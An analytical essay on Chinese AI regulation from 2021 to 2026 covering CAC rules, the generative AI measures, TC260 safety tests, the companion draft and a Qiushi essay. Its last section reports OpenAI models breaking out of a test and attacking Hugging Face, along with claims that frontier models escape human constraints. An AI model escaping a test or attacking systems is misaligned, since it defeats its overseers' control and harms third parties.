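The Department did not sign the two binding rules, but this also proves little about its involvement. The rules are departmental regulations, which ministries and agencies issue, and a party department would not normally sign one. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) lists seven issuing bodies for the generative AI rule of 2023, including the broadcasting regulator but not the Department. A signature mainly identifies who will help with enforcement, and the Department could have commented on a draft without signing the rule.

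The CAC is also a party office, and the man who signed for it was a deputy head of the Department. When the CAC began a campaign in April 2022 to enforce the recommendation rule, it addressed its orders to the internet offices of provincial party committees, as DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022) shows. So the party was involved in a government regulation whether or not the Department had signed it.

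### How far the rules came from the top

In his second paper, Sheehan credits mid-level officials, academics, journalists, engineers and company researchers with creating China's AI rules, rejecting the "popular conception" that party leaders did so through "top-down edicts". Other writers emphasise control. In *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability*, Hine and Floridi (2022) argue that the January 2022 draft of the deep synthesis rule makes platforms responsible for preserving social stability, which may reduce online freedom. They see the draft as a sign that the party is ready to protect itself against new technology. The Diplomat (2023) also describes the final rule as a means of preserving social stability, but notes that it protects people whose likeness others might use without consent.

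Sheehan largely agrees with Hine and Floridi about motive. He calls information control the "overriding" goal, and their argument concerns the draft's purpose, so it is compatible with almost any account of who wrote it. They differ in emphasis, since someone who reads only about social stability would not expect the rules to include an article on delivery drivers' rest.

*Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025), which compares AI regulation in four jurisdictions, comes closer to contradicting Sheehan. It describes China's approach as centralised and "state-led". But the disagreement is partly about wording. The CAC is a central authority, so a rule that its officials wrote with a hundred advisers is still state-led, even if no senior leader ordered any of its content.

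The main disagreement is about how much the outsiders changed. In Sheehan's examples, they add worker protections, replace a term and perhaps widen the scope, but none of them gets a duty to promote the party's preferred content removed. Between the August draft and the final recommendation rule, the CAC strengthened Article 6 by requiring companies to take measures against "harmful information". It dropped the specific fine for breaking Article 11, leaving other laws to supply the penalty, but kept the duty. Outsiders seem to have had influence where the party had no fixed view, but very little on the matter it cared about most. The decision to regulate at all also had the Central Committee's authority behind it.

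Xi's part was similarly indirect. In Sheehan's first paper, he sets the direction and acts as a final backstop. In a 2018 speech he called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, which gave officials a goal but left them to work out the details. His priorities could still influence particular articles. SAMR's campaign against the platforms followed his call for "common prosperity", and Sheehan attributes the competition article, Article 15, to that campaign, so Xi could be partly responsible for the article even if he had never heard of it.

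Another objection is that the rules don't matter because the party can ignore them whenever it likes. Sheehan reports that foreign analysts often treat the regulations as "meaningless pieces of paper" for this reason. *China's Deep Fake Law Is Fake*, an article from the American defence-electronics association AFCEA, similarly argues that Beijing has not adequately applied the deep synthesis rule and that the rule's general principles can be interpreted very widely.

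Sheehan accepts that the party's power is unchecked but argues that the rules still change what companies build, including products they export. The vagueness criticized in AFCEA's article can even make companies more careful, since they cannot be sure what officials will punish. He concedes that the rules protect people from companies but not from the party-state. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly criticizes the duties for serving the state's control of content and leaving individuals little recourse.

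Sheehan's best evidence of an effect comes from the delivery companies. In July 2022 an engineering manager at one of them told him that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan stated in its filing that its system calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. The drivers may not have gained much, since Sheehan also cites evidence, which he calls anecdotal, that their work remained gruelling and insecure.

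## 2023 to 2026: whether information control still explains the rules

The rule on generative AI is a better test of outside influence than the first two rules because this time the CAC backed down. It published a strict draft on April 11, 2023, faced three months of objections, and issued a much milder text in July. Sheehan has since revised his account of the rules several times, each time attributing less of them to information control.

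### What the CAC gave up

The April draft required providers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, and to ensure that their models' output was "true and accurate". Sheehan pointed out at the time that this might be impossible. Companies train language models on text from millions of websites, and the models sometimes make things up. The draft also repeated the standard requirement that content embody socialist core values.

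In a July 2025 history of China's AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and his colleague Scott Singer write that Chinese scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments. They add that Baidu, which had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot Ernie a month before the draft, lobbied quietly for similar changes. Some pressure also came from inside the government. Sheehan told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that officials concerned with the economy and American competition refused to sacrifice the whole industry to censor chatbots.

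Those who wanted looser AI rules had a strong case in 2023. China's economy had grown by only 3.1 percent the year before, youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June, and the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China. ChatGPT had also shown that Chinese companies were behind in AI.

The final Interim Measures call for providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, whereas the April draft required accuracy itself. They also exempt developers who do not offer a service to the public. In Digital Policy Alert's unofficial translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, Article 1 puts the "healthy development" of the technology ahead of national security. This is weak evidence that the CAC's priorities had changed, because the draft opened in much the same way. The CAC relaxed the accuracy requirement, which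 no company could guarantee meeting, but kept the duty to uphold socialist core values, so the pattern of the first two rules continued.

### The planning agency's signature

Seven bodies issued the final rule, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China is listed first and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, second. The ministries for education, science, industry and public security follow, and then the broadcasting regulator. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, the NDRC's place is a sign of its rise, because Chinese agencies measure influence partly by the order of signatures, which affects budgets and careers.

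The order of the signatories probably proves very little. The same four ministries appear in the same sequence in the September 2021 guidance on algorithms, and the NDRC normally precedes those four in official lists of the State Council's ministries. Its second place may just be protocol. The NDRC's decision to sign at all matters more, since it had signed neither of the first two rules.

Better evidence of the NDRC's rise is that it also began to promote reviews of new regulations' economic effects, including their effect on business confidence. If those reviews work as intended, they give an agency responsible for growth a regular chance to object to regulations the CAC wants. But the CAC kept the power to define unacceptable content and enforce that definition.

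### How filing turned into licensing

The text of the Interim Measures left the algorithm registry unchanged and required providers of generative AI to meet the filing duties in the two earlier rules. In practice, Sheehan reports, officials began to withhold acceptance of a filing until they were satisfied that the model was safe enough, so companies that had once only notified the government about a product now had to wait for its approval.

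At first companies and officials settled what "safe enough" meant case by case. In October 2023 TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, published a draft set of tests. According to Sheehan, the draft required that less than 4 percent of each training dataset be objectionable and that more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts be acceptable. These prompts covered subjects such as ideology, politics, race and gender. The draft also limited how many of them a model could refuse to answer, so a company could not pass by building a chatbot that never discussed politics.

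These figures come from the draft, so they are a better guide to how the committee approached the problem than to the exact marks a company needs today. The April regulation had required all output to be true, which was impossible. TC260's test gave engineers a mark they could work towards by allowing up to one sensitive answer in ten to go wrong.

According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, specialised CAC teams audited models with a strong focus on how reliably they gave appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions. *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of imagined scenarios from the newsletter ChinaTalk, also treats political content as the focus of the existing checks. In one scenario, Beijing introduces a stricter licence that "doesn't just check for politically unacceptable output" but also tests a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. This shows what people who follow the subject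 closely think the existing licence is for, though an imagined scenario is not evidence of how it works.

The CAC accepted 64 filings for generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The Carnegie paper treats the increase as a sign that officials had become confident they could control what the models produce. The annual totals exaggerate the increase, because the Interim Measures took effect only in August 2023. If all 64 filings came after that, the monthly rate rose from about 14 to about 20. More companies also had models to file by 2024, so it is unclear from these totals whether the test became easier.

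### Lenient or strict

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reads the rules very differently in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. She considers them lenient and growth-oriented. She thinks the state uses them to signal to AI companies that it wants them to succeed, and that the rules give the public little protection.

The July 2023 retreat supports her view. So does Singer and Sheehan's later judgement, in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026), that officials had spent three years streamlining compliance to avoid harming China's competitiveness. But they also write that Chinese AI companies still carry perhaps the heaviest compliance burden in the world.

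Sheehan had expected the CAC to relax. In July 2024 he went to the World AI Conference in Shanghai and talked to entrepreneurs affected by the Interim Measures. He told Colville that officials were still "very, very hands-on", constantly testing models and revising what counted as unacceptable every day or every week. Entrepreneurs have reasons to complain about regulators, and Sheehan does not say how many he spoke to. Their account is still valuable because it contradicted his expectations and describes enforcement, which readers cannot learn about from the text of a regulation.

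Zhang and those who stress censorship can both be mostly right, because they focus on different duties. A regulator can be lenient with a company whose chatbot invents facts but strict if the chatbot discusses Tiananmen. Evidence that the political tests had seriously slowed Chinese AI would count against Zhang, but the progress of companies such as DeepSeek suggests that they had not.

### From public opinion to national power

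Sheehan revised his account most clearly in the same interview. He said that from 2021 to mid-2023, AI regulation was a "public opinion management issue" that the leadership could leave to the CAC. Beginning with the Interim Measures, he said, the Politburo and the Central Committee wanted a more direct role because they had come to see AI as a matter of national power and China's position in the world.

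The first half of that statement is blunter than his own papers, in which information control was the first of several goals. The phrase is best read as a description of who was in charge and why, since it leaves out much of what the rules contained.

Sheehan's account of this period rests partly on a change in how official documents use *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) explains that the "safety/security evaluations" in the first two rules were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed people's economic and social rights. In July 2024 a major party meeting, the Third Plenum, called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. The call appears in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, while a separate section deals briefly with AI-generated content. Sheehan is confident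 that the party did not mean content this time.

This careful reading of the texts shows that the leadership had a second concern, but not that its concern with information control had shrunk. The party's official explainer on the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations but not the loss of control over advanced AI, although an article in the *People's Daily* soon afterwards came closer to discussing it. Sheehan also told Colville that deepfakes would remain a compliance matter for the CAC. The new concern therefore gained a place in party documents without replacing information control in the CAC's daily work.

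### A cycle of control and growth

The Carnegie Endowment paper of July 2025 replaces the idea of a single shift with a cycle. When China's leaders feel technologically weak, Singer and Sheehan argue, they use technology to drive growth and loosen the rules. When they feel strong, they reassert control. The authors divide the record into four periods:

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Policy |
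|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong, with a strong economy | Crackdown on technology companies, first two AI rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT, with a weak economy | Softer generative AI rule, NDRC gains influence |
| Since early 2025 | Strong after DeepSeek, with a weak economy | Unsettled |

The model explains the timing of the 2023 retreat well. It is less convincing about the first period, which the paper describes as a time of minimal regulation when worries about information control were "largely theoretical". Those years included the crackdown on Toutiao and the CAC's 2019 regulation on promoted content. The party was interested in controlling the news throughout, so the cycle seems to describe how hard officials are willing to press the AI industry.

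The cycle also offers very few turns to learn from. Singer and Sheehan defined the periods after the fact, and technological confidence and economic growth moved together in the first three, so nobody can tell which was responsible. The fourth period could have separated their effects, but Singer and Sheehan make no firm prediction for it and say Beijing's moves have become harder to anticipate.

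The paper also suggests a non-economic reason for regulating chatbots more leniently. A chatbot answers each user separately, so if it says something forbidden about Taiwan, only one person reads it. That threatens the party's control of public opinion much less than a social media post, which can reach millions.

The argument that the CAC relaxed because chatbots spread ideas poorly is good as long as platform censorship works, since users can post screenshots of a chatbot's answers, which the CAC then has to catch. The argument also doesn't fit well with the constant testing Sheehan had heard about a year earlier. And it still relies on information control, since it implies that the CAC was ranking technologies by their effect on public opinion.

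### Labels, companions and jobs

The CAC's next rule was again about content. In March 2025 it issued measures on labelling AI-generated material, which took effect on September 1. Providers must attach visible notices and put a hidden tag in the file's data. The deep synthesis rule had already required both kinds of marking, but this time a national standard with the technical details took effect on the same day as the regulation. Singer and Sheehan present this pairing as the main advance, because the earlier rules had left companies unsure how to comply.

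Labels help people spot fraud, and they also help officials trace material they dislike. In 2024, Sheehan predicted to Colville that enforcement would be selective. He expected the CAC to punish a platform that let an unlabelled piece of disinformation go viral, but to ignore influencers who use AI copies of themselves to save time. If he is right, officials will use political judgement to decide which violations of a broad rule to pursue.

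The draft on AI companions, from the last days of 2025, is the best evidence that the CAC's agenda has widened. It applies to products that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. Providers would have to assess users' dependence, remind them to take a break after two hours, and let them leave without obstruction. If a user clearly raises self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation, and if that user is a minor or elderly, the company would also have to reach a guardian or emergency contact. Systems could not impersonate an elderly person's relatives. Companies would also need each user's separate consent to train models on conversations. Singer and Sheehan expected the CAC to soften or drop this requirement because it would hurt the industry so badly.

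They describe the companion draft as "moving well beyond" the early focus on content controls. That seems right, since none of its main provisions has much to do with what people think of the party, and Chinese discussions of the subject often cite a US case in which a mother sued Character.ai after her teenage son's suicide. But the concern with social harms isn't new. China had long limited minors' time on video games, and the 2021 recommendation rule already told companies not to design algorithms that induced users "to become addicted or spend too much". The draft also fits the second of Sheehan's original three goals, dealing with AI's social harms. The change is that a rule could now start from that goal instead of adding it to a rule about content.

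The rule's scope was still unsettled in February 2026. Almost any chatbot can sound human and respond to feelings, so a broad reading would cover nearly all of them. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, proposed applying the rule to conversations that meet two of three criteria: the system actively recognises emotions, the results affect its answers, and it replies in a structured, empathetic style. As with the generative AI rule, the size of the burden would largely depend on the committee's technical definitions.

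Employment is another new subject. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan finds that fear of unemployment caused by AI has risen sharply over two years among ordinary people, policy specialists and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. He adds that the party is also concerned about the public's anxiety itself. This is a concern about public opinion, and it shows how easily an economic problem can also become a matter for the propaganda system.

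### The AI law that kept receding

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft AI law for the legislature. A month later Sheehan wrote that a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision. He added that there were no firm deadlines.

Sheehan's forecast of a general AI law was wrong, and he corrected it fairly quickly. In February 2024 he wrote that China was debating whether to have such a law. By September he thought the text was most likely at least two years away. Colville noted that an unofficial draft had been circulating since August 2023, but it was not the government bill Sheehan had expected. The Carnegie Endowment paper later reported that Beijing had delayed the law in favour of small changes to existing rules. The news site ifeng reported that on November 3, 2026, the NDRC said China would speed up AI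 legislation, which suggests that the general law was still unfinished.

Sheehan originally reasoned that China would regulate AI as it had the internet, where a series of narrow regulations led up to the Cybersecurity Law. He did not foresee how much officials would come to value being able to rewrite a rule in a few months. ChatGPT came out five days after the CAC had finalised its deep synthesis rule, and a law would have been much harder to fix. The delay in passing an AI law also left the CAC's separate rules as the core of the system for longer than he had expected, which is one reason a regulator of online content still matters so much to Chinese AI.

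### A warning in the party's journal

The strongest sign of a concern beyond content was an essay by Qing Yuan, published in *Qiushi* on November 16, 2026. It stated that frontier models were already showing signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from human expectations and might even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some may read the essay as the journal's view, with no change of policy behind it, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

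The rest of the essay gives some support to that caution. It is about global governance and criticises unnamed countries for export controls and for making rules in exclusive groups. It supports firm safety limits and human control, but also room for companies to experiment. Its list of dangers begins with deepfakes and "cognitive manipulation", including forged recordings of politicians that stirred up opinion in several countries. The passage on human survival comes last, though the essay calls that danger more alarming.

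The essay had a precedent in a July commentary by Zhong Yan on *Qiushi*'s website, which discussed the OpenAI models that had broken out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Zhong quoted people on both sides and reported a growing view that loss of control was a real risk, but also presented the incident as proof that the American approach pays too little attention to safety. Official writers may therefore stress the danger partly because it can help them in arguments with Washington. The worry may still be sincere, but this motive makes a published essay a poor measure of how worried the leadership is.

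Foreign reporting from September 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether information control still explains the rules. The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worried researchers at the American company Anthropic. A day later, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in the same paper's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing had rejected American "fearmongering" and more immediately feared people using AI to tear society apart.

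On November 27, *Qiushi*'s website republished the journal's warning in a shorter article on the challenges of governing AI.
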